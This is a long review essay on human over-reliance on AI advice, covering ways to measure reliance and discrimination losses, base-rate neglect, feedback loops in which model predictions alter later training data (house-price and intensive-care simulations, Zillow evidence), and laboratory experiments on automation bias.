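Guo and colleagues noticed a contradiction in how researchers describe over-reliance. When people using an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to be following it too little. Yet in several studies with this result, researchers traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which counts as following the AI too much. Guo and colleagues' framework avoids the contradiction by comparing people with an ideal reasoner who has the same information, rather than with someone who already knows the right answer.

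The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the person or always following the system, whichever is higher. The *rational benchmark* is the score of a reasoner who sees each case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and picks the one more likely to be right. The difference between the two scores is the most that combining the person's and the system's answers can improve on the baseline.

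A real person can score below the benchmark by following the system too often or too rarely, which is *reliance loss*, or by following it in the wrong cases, which is *discrimination loss*. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues calculate the score someone would get by following the system as often as the real person does, but in the best-chosen cases. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus this score, and discrimination loss is this score minus the person's actual score.

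Suppose that 100 of the doctor's 340 disagreements with the program involve patients she has examined by hand. She is right in 70 of these cases and the program is right in 30. In the other 240 disagreements, the program is always right. If she always followed the program, she would make 900 correct diagnoses, which is the baseline. If she followed it in the 240 cases but relied on her own judgment in the 100, she would make 940, which is the benchmark. The table shows how three doctors in her position might fall short of that benchmark.

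| How the doctor behaves | Disagreements in which she follows the program | Correct diagnoses | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | All 340 | 900 | 40 | 0 |
| Follows at the ideal rate, but often in the wrong cases | 240 (50 of them examined patients) | 870 | 0 | 70 |
| Follows slightly too often, and sometimes in the wrong cases | 300 (70 of them examined patients) | 902 | 24 | 14 |

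The losses here are in diagnoses per 1,000. Guo and colleagues divide them by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 40 here, to compare different experiments. The doctor who follows at the ideal rate switches from a right answer to a wrong one 35 times, half as often as the doctor who always follows. She still gets 30 fewer diagnoses right.

In one experiment that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked each participant to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine. Berger and colleagues report that the AI judged about 87% of the reviews correctly, and people without help about 51%. A participant could expect to score about 87% by accepting every AI verdict without reading the reviews. If the AI's errors were independent of people's, the AI would also be right in roughly 87% of the cases where they disagreed.

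In all five conditions that showed the AI's verdict, participants scored below the baseline. Even an ideal reasoner who followed the AI only as often as the participants did would have scored below it, so they followed the AI too rarely. The benchmark was only marginally above the baseline, because people who are barely better than a coin flip can add little to the AI's verdict. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together.

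They also found that participants who learned the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explaining each verdict, but the two groups had a similar reliance loss. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell which verdicts to accept. It is not obvious how it could, because the figure was the same for every review.

An experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues with law school admission questions gave a different result. The experimenters chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants beat the baseline but followed the AI more often than the ideal reasoner would have. This over-reliance reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would probably not have helped much.

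The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a review that appears only once doesn't show how often the AI is right on similar reviews. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal reasoner knows the observed outcomes, which sets the benchmark too high. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

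Mikhaylova and colleagues propose judging the reasoning instead of the outcome, which is useful for decisions such as hiring, where the right answer may never be known. They argue that over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect. A person who commits this error takes the system's reliability as the probability that its answer is right, and ignores how likely that answer was beforehand. They write Bayes' rule for a positive result as

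probability = recall × prior ÷ [recall × prior + false positive rate × (1 − prior)]

Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags, and the prior is the probability before the system gives its answer.

Only about one in fifty alarms from the warning system described earlier is real, but someone who ignored how rare faults are would think each alarm had a 95% chance of being real.

The prior can also come from the person's own examination of the case. A doctor who is 70% sure that a bone is healthy has a prior of 30% for a fracture. If a program with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate reports a fracture, the formula gives a probability of 79%, as in the disagreement above. If she neglected her own evidence, she would put the probability at 90% but make the same decision. If she had been 95% sure that the bone was healthy, the correct probability would be 32%, and the same neglect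 would lead her to treat a bone that is probably healthy. Base-rate neglect therefore harms the decision only when the other evidence is strong enough to outweigh the system's prediction.

There is only partial evidence that people reason this way. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) told 46 people that colds are very common and dengue fever is very rare, then asked them to diagnose fictitious patients. Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue less often than colds, so they did not neglect that base rate, but they chose influenza about as often as colds. Advice from a tool trained on too many dengue cases pushed them towards dengue, but they also ignored most of that tool's good advice. Their relative AI reliance averaged 0.12, compared with 0.55 for a tool trained on balanced data, and base-rate neglect alone would not explain why they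 ignored so much good advice.

In a later paper, *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026) reanalyse data on forensic decisions and conclude that the error may occur in some cases and not others, rather than being a stable trait. They add that making an AI more accurate may worsen over-reliance. That could happen if people take its accuracy as the chance that it is right in a given case. But greater accuracy also makes deference more reasonable. When a 95% accurate doctor disagrees with a 90% accurate program, the program is right 32% of the time. If the program is 98% accurate, it is right 72% of the time when they disagree, so she should defer to it.

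### When checking costs effort

Not looking for other evidence can also be reasonable, because checking takes time. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a fully rational person who receives advice, decides how much more information is worth gathering, and then acts. They prove that advice can lower the average quality of the person's decisions when a question has three or more possible answers, but never when it has two.

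In a small example of how advice can do harm, a treatment helps patients with a severe condition, slightly helps low-risk patients and injures a third group. Without advice, the doctor runs tests before deciding. Advice can make her confident enough to skip them, even though they would have improved her decision. When such harm is possible, moderately informative advice can be worse than none, but highly informative advice is better.

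The doctor in this model stops checking when checking is no longer worth the effort to her. A hospital that cares only about the quality of the diagnosis will want her to check more than she would choose to. Some behaviour that fits the 1996 definition of automation bias, in which automated cues replace a vigilant search for information, could therefore come from a conflict between the doctor's interests and the hospital's rather than from an error in reasoning.

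### What makes deference a fault

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call automation bias weak when people follow a system without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong when they have seen that evidence and follow the system anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as undue deference.

A reviewer objected that the strong form may be rational, since someone unsure of her own judgment might sensibly prefer the system's. The philosophers reply that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the person is. That seems right, but they would detect excessive trust by checking whether decisions turned out to be correct, and errors can occur without it. The doctor who always follows the 90% program still makes 100 errors, even though she trusts it no more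 than its performance warrants.

In the tumour cell study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists adopted AI estimates that contradicted their own in 67 cases. This corrected 29 answers and made 38 correct answers wrong. Comparing the two counts gives better evidence of excessive trust than the 38 alone, because it suggests that deferring to the AI did not improve accuracy overall. But the difference is small, and some pathologists may have changed their estimates for other reasons in the two weeks between readings.

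They also imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. A scoring system labels her high-risk. The officer knows that its data include too few people with such incomes, but he defers to it because it has usually been right. He seems to be at fault because he ignored a sign that the system was weak in this case, which Guo and colleagues would count as a failure of discrimination. The example does not show that deferring is wrong when no such sign exists.

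Jovchevski and colleagues raise two further objections that do not depend on accuracy. The first is that deferring to a program undermines the user's autonomy. If a radiologist is confident that a lung nodule needs follow-up but discharges the patient because the program classifies the nodule as benign, she acts against her own judgment. They accept that this argument doesn't cover someone who is unsure and believes the program is more likely to be right.

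The second complaint is that when lives or basic interests are at stake, a human has a duty to answer for the decision with reasons that apply to the case. They argue that the system's general reliability is not enough on its own. They accept that deference can be rational when a system far outperforms people on tasks that people cannot feasibly check, and that a person may follow a system after critical reflection.

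This is a good argument for requiring people to look at the evidence, but a weaker one for requiring them to act on their own conclusions. Looking need not reduce accuracy if a doctor can still side with the program, and it gives her a chance to notice that the program has received the wrong patient's X-ray. If she had to act on her own conclusion and was right 70% of the time, she would misdiagnose 200 more patients per 1,000 than the program. Those patients could also demand a justification, and "I used my own judgment" would be a poor one if she knew the program was more accurate.

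It is hard to judge whether following a prediction is reasonable when a person has examined the case, still disagrees with the system, and follows it because of its record. For a diagnosis that later tests can confirm, a well-measured record on similar patients seems a good enough reason. A record is a weaker reason to refuse a loan or detain a defendant. It may show how well the system predicts a rough proxy for what matters, and the person affected can't dispute the system's average accuracy as she could a claim about her own case.

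Accountability can also distort decisions, depending on what people have to answer for. In the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a worker whose evaluator penalises reliance on AI keeps some answers she should have changed. If the system is 90% accurate and the penalty is worth ten percentage points of accuracy, she will overrule it whenever she is more than 80% sure of her own answer. Jovchevski and colleagues describe the opposite pressure on doctors who risk being flagged as overprescribers if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system. They also describe an experiment by Skitka's group in which accountability reduced errors only when participants had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

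## Models in which predictions shape later training data

When a doctor follows a program's wrong diagnosis, the mistake harms one patient. It can affect other patients too if the hospital records her decision as the correct answer and later retrains the program on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, cites Khritankov's argument that such feedback loops can cause concept drift, a change over time in the data a model has to predict.

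Mathematical models of these loops assume values for usage and adherence and show where a given combination of the two would lead.

### A simulated housing market

In his 2021 paper, Khritankov simulated the website described earlier, which estimates house prices and learns from later sales. The simulation uses the Boston housing data, a standard set of about 500 records. It starts with 30% of the records, trains a model on three quarters of those and keeps the remaining quarter for testing.

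A user then looks up the next house. With probability 1 − *p*, the user ignores the estimate and the house sells for the price in the original data. With probability *p*, the user relies on the estimate, and the simulation draws a price at random from a bell curve centred on it. The variance of that curve is *s* times the model's mean squared error on the test records. The new sale replaces the oldest record in the data window. About every 20 sales, the program retrains the model on the current window and tests it again.

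Although a larger *p* means more usage, a larger *s* means looser adherence. At *s* = 0, everyone who relies on the estimate sells at exactly that price. At *s* = 1, their prices scatter around the estimate as widely as the model's errors. Because *s* multiplies a squared error, the typical departure from the estimate is proportional to the square root of *s*. If the model is typically off by 20%, users with *s* = 0.25 typically depart from its estimate by 10%.

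Khritankov ran the simulation with a linear model (ridge regression) and with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. He scored both by R², the share of the variation in prices that a model accounts for. For both models, R² rose towards a perfect score of 1 over the rounds. The linear model started out worse but overtook the trees after several rounds.

The score rose faster when *p* was close to 1 or *s* was close to 0. When *p* was below 0.5, the score sometimes fell short of 1 or even declined, because the users' random prices added noise to the data. At *p* = 0.75, the linear model approached a perfect score if *s* was below about 1.25, but the trees did so only if *s* was below 0.5. The trees also became erratic when the program retrained them after almost every sale.

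Khritankov's rule of thumb from these runs is that a loop is possible when *p* may exceed 0.5 and *s* may fall below 1.0. This is a rough screening rule based on one small data set, and the trees' limit of 0.5 shows that the boundary depends on the algorithm.

### The usage rate at which a loop starts

Khritankov's 2023 paper, *Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems*, derives a threshold for usage instead. Let *L* be the model's average loss on the test records, for example its mean squared error. When users accept a prediction, the expected loss on that item is

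*s₀* + *s₁L*

where *s₀* is a fixed amount of deviation and *s₁* sets how much the deviation grows with the model's own error. As with *s*, a smaller *s₁* means closer adherence.

Suppose the loss starts at *L₀*, and *s₀* is zero. Once users' decisions have entered the test records, a share *p* of the records has a loss of *s₁L₀* and the rest still have a loss of *L₀*. The new average is

*L₁* = (1 − *p*)*L₀* + *p s₁L₀*

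so the loss has fallen by *p*(1 − *s₁*)*L₀*. But the loss also moves a little whenever the program retrains the model, because an algorithm learns slightly different things from slightly different data. The constant *A* bounds this instability as a share of the loss. A loop starts only if the fall is larger than the instability could produce, which requires a usage rate of at least

*p₀* = *A* ÷ (1 − *s₁*)

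The fall depends on the product of how often people use the system and how closely they follow it, much like the formula for influence, *p* × *a*. If *s₀* is above zero, the threshold is higher.

With *A* = 0.05 and *s₁* = 0.3, a loop can start once people use 7% of predictions. Raising *s₁* to 0.9 raises the threshold to 50%, the same figure as in the rule of thumb. If *A* is 0.2 and *s₁* is 0.9, the threshold is 200%, so no loop can start even if every seller relies on every estimate. The small fall in loss from such loose adherence would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between one retraining and the next. This may be why the boosted trees, usually less stable than a linear model, needed a smaller *s*.

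### Where the loop settles

Once a loop has started, the recorded loss keeps falling until another round no longer changes it. At that point the loss on accepted items is *s₁L*, so

*L* = (1 − *p*)*L₀* + *p s₁L*

and solving for *L* gives

*L* = (1 − *p*)*L₀* ÷ (1 − *p s₁*)

The table applies both formulas with *A* = 0.05.

| Adherence parameter *s₁* | Threshold usage | Final loss at *p* = 0.5 | Final loss at *p* = 0.7 |
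|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (close adherence) | 0.07 | 59% of *L₀* | 38% of *L₀* |
| 0.9 (loose adherence) | 0.50 | 91% of *L₀* | 81% of *L₀* |

Different habits can produce the same final loss. The loss settles at 50% of its starting level if half of all sellers copy the estimate exactly, or if two thirds of sellers use it with *s₁* = 0.5. A developer who saw the recorded loss fall by half could not tell from that how many people were using the model.

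The formula does not fit all of the 2021 results. At *p* = 0.75 and *s* = 1.2, it gives a rising loss, but the linear model's R² in the simulation approached 1. R² differs from loss in that it also depends on how widely prices vary, and the simulation ran for a limited number of rounds.

### Why the improvement is an illusion

The model seems to become more accurate because its test records come from the same period as its training records, and users' decisions have altered both. Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 if nobody had seen an estimate, and the model values it at $330,000, an error of $30,000. If the seller relies on the estimate and gets $327,000, the measured error is only $3,000, even though the model's estimate has not changed.

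In the formula, the loss on sales where people ignored the estimate stays at *L₀*. With *p* = 0.7 and *s₁* = 0.3, the overall loss falls to 38% of its starting level, but only because the loss on the other sales falls to about 11%. A developer could detect this false improvement by scoring the model only on sales where nobody had used the estimate. This requires a usage log and works only if those houses resemble the rest, which they may not, since people may ignore an estimate because their house is unusual.

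Khritankov also suggests running a simple, stable baseline model alongside the main one as a check. If the baseline keeps getting better for no apparent reason, people may be moving their decisions towards the predictions. The market could also have become easier to predict, so the improvement is only a reason to investigate.

### Errors that collapse, spread or stay the same

Feedback can also make the recorded error grow. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, track the whole distribution of a model's errors instead of their average. They describe each round by a factor that narrows or widens the distribution. If it narrows without limit, the errors concentrate at zero and the model appears perfect. If it widens without limit, the chance of an error in any fixed range approaches zero. If the factor levels off, the distribution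 stops changing.

Their theorem doesn't determine which values of *p* and *s* lead to which outcome, so they ran simulations with two artificial data sets of 2,000 records each. The distribution of errors narrowed towards a spike with *p* = 1 and *s* = 0, spread out with *p* = 1 and *s* = 3, and barely changed with *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.9.

Applying the 2023 paper's equation round by round gives the same three results. If everyone copies the estimate, the loss drops to zero. If everyone relies on it with *s₁* = 3, the loss triples each round. At *p* = 0.1 and *s₁* = 0.9, the loss settles at 99% of its starting level. In general, the loss grows without limit once *p* × *s₁* reaches 1.

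The simulations used only linear models, and the setting that produced runaway errors seems unrealistic. With *p* = 1 and *s* = 3, every seller would have to start from the estimate and then depart from it at random, by more than the model's typical error. Real sellers who depart that far from an estimate probably have a reason, such as a new kitchen or a leaking roof, and their prices would then add useful information to the training data.

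### False alarms in intensive care

In the housing simulation, users follow the estimate whether it is too high or too low. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studies a loop in which only one kind of error feeds back. Its model predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and the doctors believe it, they may give the patient palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies, so the hospital's records show a correct prediction. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the doctors treat the patient, who dies anyway, and the records still show the error.

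The team simulated this with records of 31,269 stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model raised a false alarm, the simulation changed the patient's outcome to death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust. Trust here combines usage and adherence, because a doctor who never sees an alarm has the same effect on the data as one who dismisses it.

The altered records can outnumber the real deaths. Among 1,000 patients, 100 die and 900 would survive. At the simulation's starting rate, the model raises false alarms for 20% of the survivors, or 180 patients. If the doctors act on every alarm, the records show 280 deaths. If they act on half, the records show 190.

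After each update, the program reset the model's alarm threshold to keep the false alarm rate at 20%. It calculated that rate partly from the altered records, where many false alarms now counted as correct, so the true rate rose with each update. The researchers could see this because they had set aside test records that the model's predictions could not alter. A hospital whose doctors all use the system would have no such records from after the system's introduction.

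AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, did not reveal the problem. For a logistic regression model, it stayed stable while the false alarm rate rose, because the updates had moved the boundary between predicted death and predicted survival but had hardly changed the order of the patients.

Lower trust slowed the rise considerably. Adam and colleagues tried fixed levels of trust from 50% to 100%, and also let trust fall as the model's false alarm rate rose. Letting trust vary helped with an XGBoost model but not with a random forest. The simulated doctors judged the model by its false alarm rate on the original training records. That rate fell as the random forest's threshold rose, so the doctors trusted the model more as it got worse on new patients.

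Retraining on only the most recent year of data was one of the worst options when the model's predictions affected later records, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to changes in hospital records. Keeping the old records slowed the damage because they reflected decisions doctors had made without the model. The best remedy the team tried was to leave every patient the model had flagged out of later training data. This worked almost as well as removing only the false alarms that had changed the records, but a real hospital could not identify those false alarms.

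Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. It assumes that whenever doctors believe a false alarm, the patient dies, though many of these patients would presumably survive. The assumption affects how fast the effect develops, but not its direction.

### How long a mistake lasts

Even if the recorded error can't be trusted, a model that starts with a wrong estimate will correct it under certain conditions, which Hardt (2026) gives in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that the average outcome is a stable signal that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, plus the model's current prediction multiplied by a number *β*. This number measures how much the prediction influences the outcome. For instance, a site may promote videos that it expects people to watch for longer, and the promotion may cause people to watch them for longer.

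Hardt proves that with unlimited data, retraining settles at a fixed point if *β* is between −1 and 1. Each round multiplies the distance from that point by *β*, so at *β* = 0.3, 30% of the initial distance remains after one round and 9% after two. When *β* is 1 or more, retraining can still settle if the developer adds a large enough penalty on extreme predictions. The predictions then stay in the right proportion to one another but may be too high or too low overall.

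Khritankov's simulation fits this description. A share *p* of prices centres on the estimate and the rest centre on what the houses would have sold for without it, so *β* equals *p*. With enough data, the estimates therefore return to the undistorted prices as long as some people ignore them. At *p* = 0.7, an error in the estimates shrinks by 30% each time new sales replace all the data in the window.

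The value of *s* does not affect this, because it changes how widely prices scatter around the estimate but not their centre. In this model, usage alone determines how long a mistake lasts, while usage and adherence together determine how accurate the model appears. However, a window of about 150 sales is far from unlimited data, so the scatter would add new errors in every round.

Hardt also shows how to calculate *β* from three successive versions of a model, without observing any users. Suppose the estimate for a house goes from $300,000 to $330,000 and then to $339,000. The second change is 0.3 times the first, so in the unpenalised case *β* is 0.3, and the estimate will settle at about $343,000. The method works only if the market and the model's influence stay constant between versions. In a rising market, the changes would include real growth in prices as well as the effect of the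 loop. The method measures only the combined influence of usage and adherence, not each one separately.

### Evidence from Zillow

The American property site Zillow publishes an algorithmic valuation, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. Zillow updates these valuations with data on listings and sales, so the Zestimate is a real example of the system Khritankov simulated. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021.

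A Zestimate and a sale price may both be high simply because a house is good. To isolate the Zestimate's effect, the economists used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and valuations jumped for reasons unrelated to the local market. They found that a 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the seller's asking price by 0.733%. Among homes listed within about a month of an algorithm change, the increase was 0.579%. Once a home was on the market, a 1% higher Zestimate raised its sale price by 0.081%, holding the asking price constant.

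Fu and colleagues then put these estimates into a simulation of 10,000 similar homes and raised all the Zestimates by an average of 20%. Asking and sale prices jumped but returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. They explain that each step passes on only part of the error, and that averaging across comparable homes reduces the effect of errors about any one home.

The simulation may make errors fade too quickly because it leaves out any effect the Zestimate has on sale prices through asking prices. It assumes that a 1% higher Zestimate raises the sale price by only 0.081%, the estimate with asking prices held constant. In the same data, homes with a 1% higher asking price sold for 0.939% more. This is not a causal estimate, since better houses have higher asking prices. If it were, a 1% higher Zestimate would raise the sale price by about 0.7% through the asking price alone. Errors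 would still eventually disappear, because a 1% error would raise sale prices by less than 1%, but about 15% of an error would remain after five rounds. With the simulation's 0.081%, less than 1% would remain after two.

The team also tested whether disturbances fade in actual home prices. After the United States declared a national emergency over Covid-19 in March 2020, homes sold for unexpectedly high prices relative to their asking prices in some postal areas and unexpectedly low prices in others. If the loop amplified such disturbances, the gap between the two groups should have widened. Asking prices were 4% to 5% higher in the first group from May to August, and from September the difference was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence against a growing gap but weaker evidence that the gap closed, because the estimate for September and October was still 2.7%, with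 a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, also used changes to the algorithm and estimated an average influence of 15%, meaning that a $10,000 rise in a home's Zestimate raises its expected sale price by $1,500. At that rate, errors would fade quickly.

Like an average weight of advice, this figure could mean that 15% of sellers copy the Zestimate exactly or that everyone moves 15% of the way towards it. Sale prices alone can't distinguish these cases, because they don't record who looked at the Zestimate. But the model would appear more accurate if everyone moved part of the way. Its recorded squared error would then fall to 72% of what it would otherwise be, because each error would shrink by 15% before being squared, compared with 85% if 15% of sellers copied the estimate.

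The second case also shows a limit of Khritankov's model. When a seller moves her price 15% of the way toward the estimate, the price still mostly reflects what she knows about the house, and the algorithm can learn from it. In Khritankov's simulation, anyone who relies on the estimate sets a price equal to the estimate plus random noise. With *p* = 1, the algorithm would never learn anything more about houses, however large *s* was.

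### People who differ and change

In Khritankov's models, *p* and *s* are fixed and all users are alike. Buyers and sellers also see the same estimate and regard it as an unbiased market average. Keeping *p* and *s* fixed is a particular problem for long-run predictions, because more people may use a predictive model, and follow it more closely, if it appears to improve.

Malik and Manzoor modeled how Zillow's home price estimates, called Zestimates, affect the sale prices on which the algorithm is later trained. Zillow shows a range around each Zestimate, and a narrower range signals more confidence. When sellers rely on the Zestimate, sale prices move closer to it, so the algorithm underestimates its error and reports a narrower range. Sellers then rely on it even more. In the model, if nothing interrupts this process, reliance reaches 100%, and neither estimates nor sale prices depend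 any longer on what people would otherwise have paid.

The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. Malik and Manzoor found that sellers' reliance on the Zestimate varied with the width of its range. After Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average width increased from 22.7% to 24.7% even though the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. This pattern would make sense if the earlier ranges had been too narrow, but Malik and Manzoor accept that it does not confirm their model. Average reliance was also 15%, far below 100%.

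Relying on an estimate can also leave people better off. In *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (2025), Runshan Fu and four colleagues find that the Zestimate increased sellers' profits and buyers' gains on average. It made sellers less uncertain about what their homes were worth, so they could wait for a buyer who valued the home more. Poorer neighbourhoods benefited most, even though the Zestimate tends to be less accurate there, because their residents had been more uncertain to begin with.

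Differences between users also affect how long a mistake lasts, even if nobody's habits change. Suppose sellers use the estimate for 90% of sales in one half of a city and 10% in the other, and the model learns prices separately for each half. Average usage is 50%, and if it were 50% everywhere, only 3% of a mistake would remain after five complete refreshes of the data. In the half with heavy usage, 59% would remain. Hardt's equations allow influence to vary between cases and over time, so they can represent such a city. But when influence changes over time, researchers can't estimate its strength from successive versions of the model without further assumptions, and would have to measure people's behaviour directly.

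## Laboratory experiments in which everyone sees the advice

Most laboratory experiments show every participant the recommendation, so they measure adherence but not usage. But experimenters can control things that a hospital or a bank can't. They know the right answer, decide when the advice will be wrong, and can give some participants no advice to measure how often people make the same mistakes unaided.

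### A simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students the flight task described earlier, half of them with an automated monitor. The students used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch the gauges and press a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map. The eight flights, each about eight minutes long, included 100 gauge and map events. The monitor handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

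Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or 41%, while students without it missed only 3%. The monitor therefore accounts for nearly all of these omission errors. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the gauges and the map contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. These commission errors have no comparison figure, because students without a monitor received no wrong instructions.

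Skitka reports that students thought the monitor caught 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, so too much faith in it does not seem to explain their errors. Students who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, but they answered that question after the flights and may have been explaining what they had already done. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task, among the likely causes, since people may treat the computer as a member of the team.

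Over all 100 events in the 1999 article's experiment, students with the monitor responded correctly to 88.7 on average and students without it to 83.7. Those with the monitor gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. According to the article's abstract, people without an aid outperformed those with one, but that is true only of the events on which the monitor failed. An experiment that scored only such events would make a useful system look harmful.

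Professional pilots also followed false warnings. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that pilots often "remembered" expected cues that had not been present. People's own accounts are therefore poor evidence of whether they checked.

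### A score for teachers

In a very different task, people hardly followed the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked 605 Dutch citizens to play members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, a table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the score, and half that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe.

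Only 11.5% of the people shown an algorithmic score dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% of those shown a consultants' score. In a second experiment with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert, and they report no automation bias in that sense. By that test, someone who blindly obeyed both algorithms and consultants would not be biased. The low percentages also suggest little automation bias in the psychologists' sense, since few people disregarded the written evaluation. In the first experiment, 11.2% of the algorithm group dismissed the third teacher, whom neither source had ranked last. Some of the 11.5% who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher may therefore have chosen carelessly instead of following the score.

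It is less clear that participants were right to disregard the algorithm's score. A score with 95% accuracy would normally deserve more weight than a few lines from a personnel officer. Because the task had no correct answer, we can't tell whether participants judged well or were too sceptical. They disregarded the consultants' score about as often, so any scepticism was not specific to algorithms.

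The second experiment also tested *selective adherence*, a tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a common Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted its direction.

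Most of the difference came from participants given a consultants' score (12.9% against 6.2%) rather than an algorithmic one (11.6% against 10.6%). That contrast may be due to chance, but this experiment alone is only weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite experiments by Green and Chen, in which members of the public followed a risk score more when it rated a black defendant high-risk or a white defendant low-risk.

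The third experiment took place in February 2021 with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. A month earlier, the government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. Only 4.8% of the civil servants followed the algorithmic score, compared with 8.6% for the consultants' score. They were also less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0%) than the Dutch one (8.3%).

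Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants wary. A third of them mentioned it unprompted as an example of government use of algorithms. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, adherence to the algorithm was not significantly lower than adherence to the consultants. If this explanation is right, adherence can change quickly with the news. But civil servants answering a survey linked to the government may also have avoided choices that looked discriminatory.

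### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

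Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right half the time conflicts with a first answer about half the time, so the switch fraction (the share of these conflicts in which participants changed their answer) would be about 46% if nobody changed an answer that the advice agreed with.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know whether knowledge of AI affects how people respond to it. They built an index from participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. With AI advice, people at the bottom of the index switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with moderate scores and fell to 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

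The curve describes adherence, but not necessarily automation bias, because it includes switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. On average, participants had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly during practice, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer. Better evidence comes from participants who had done poorly during practice, among whom the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

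In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a picture guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the survey participants 9.0%.

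Judging by the number of rounds, these are probably shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, about half of which had correct advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, according to a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

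Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting right advice, in 44.4% of cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. They infer that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more receptive to right advice. But if only half of the rounds had right advice, these figures would mean that people rejected about nine in ten right recommendations. The figures probably include people who kept an answer that was already right, so they are weak evidence of aversion.

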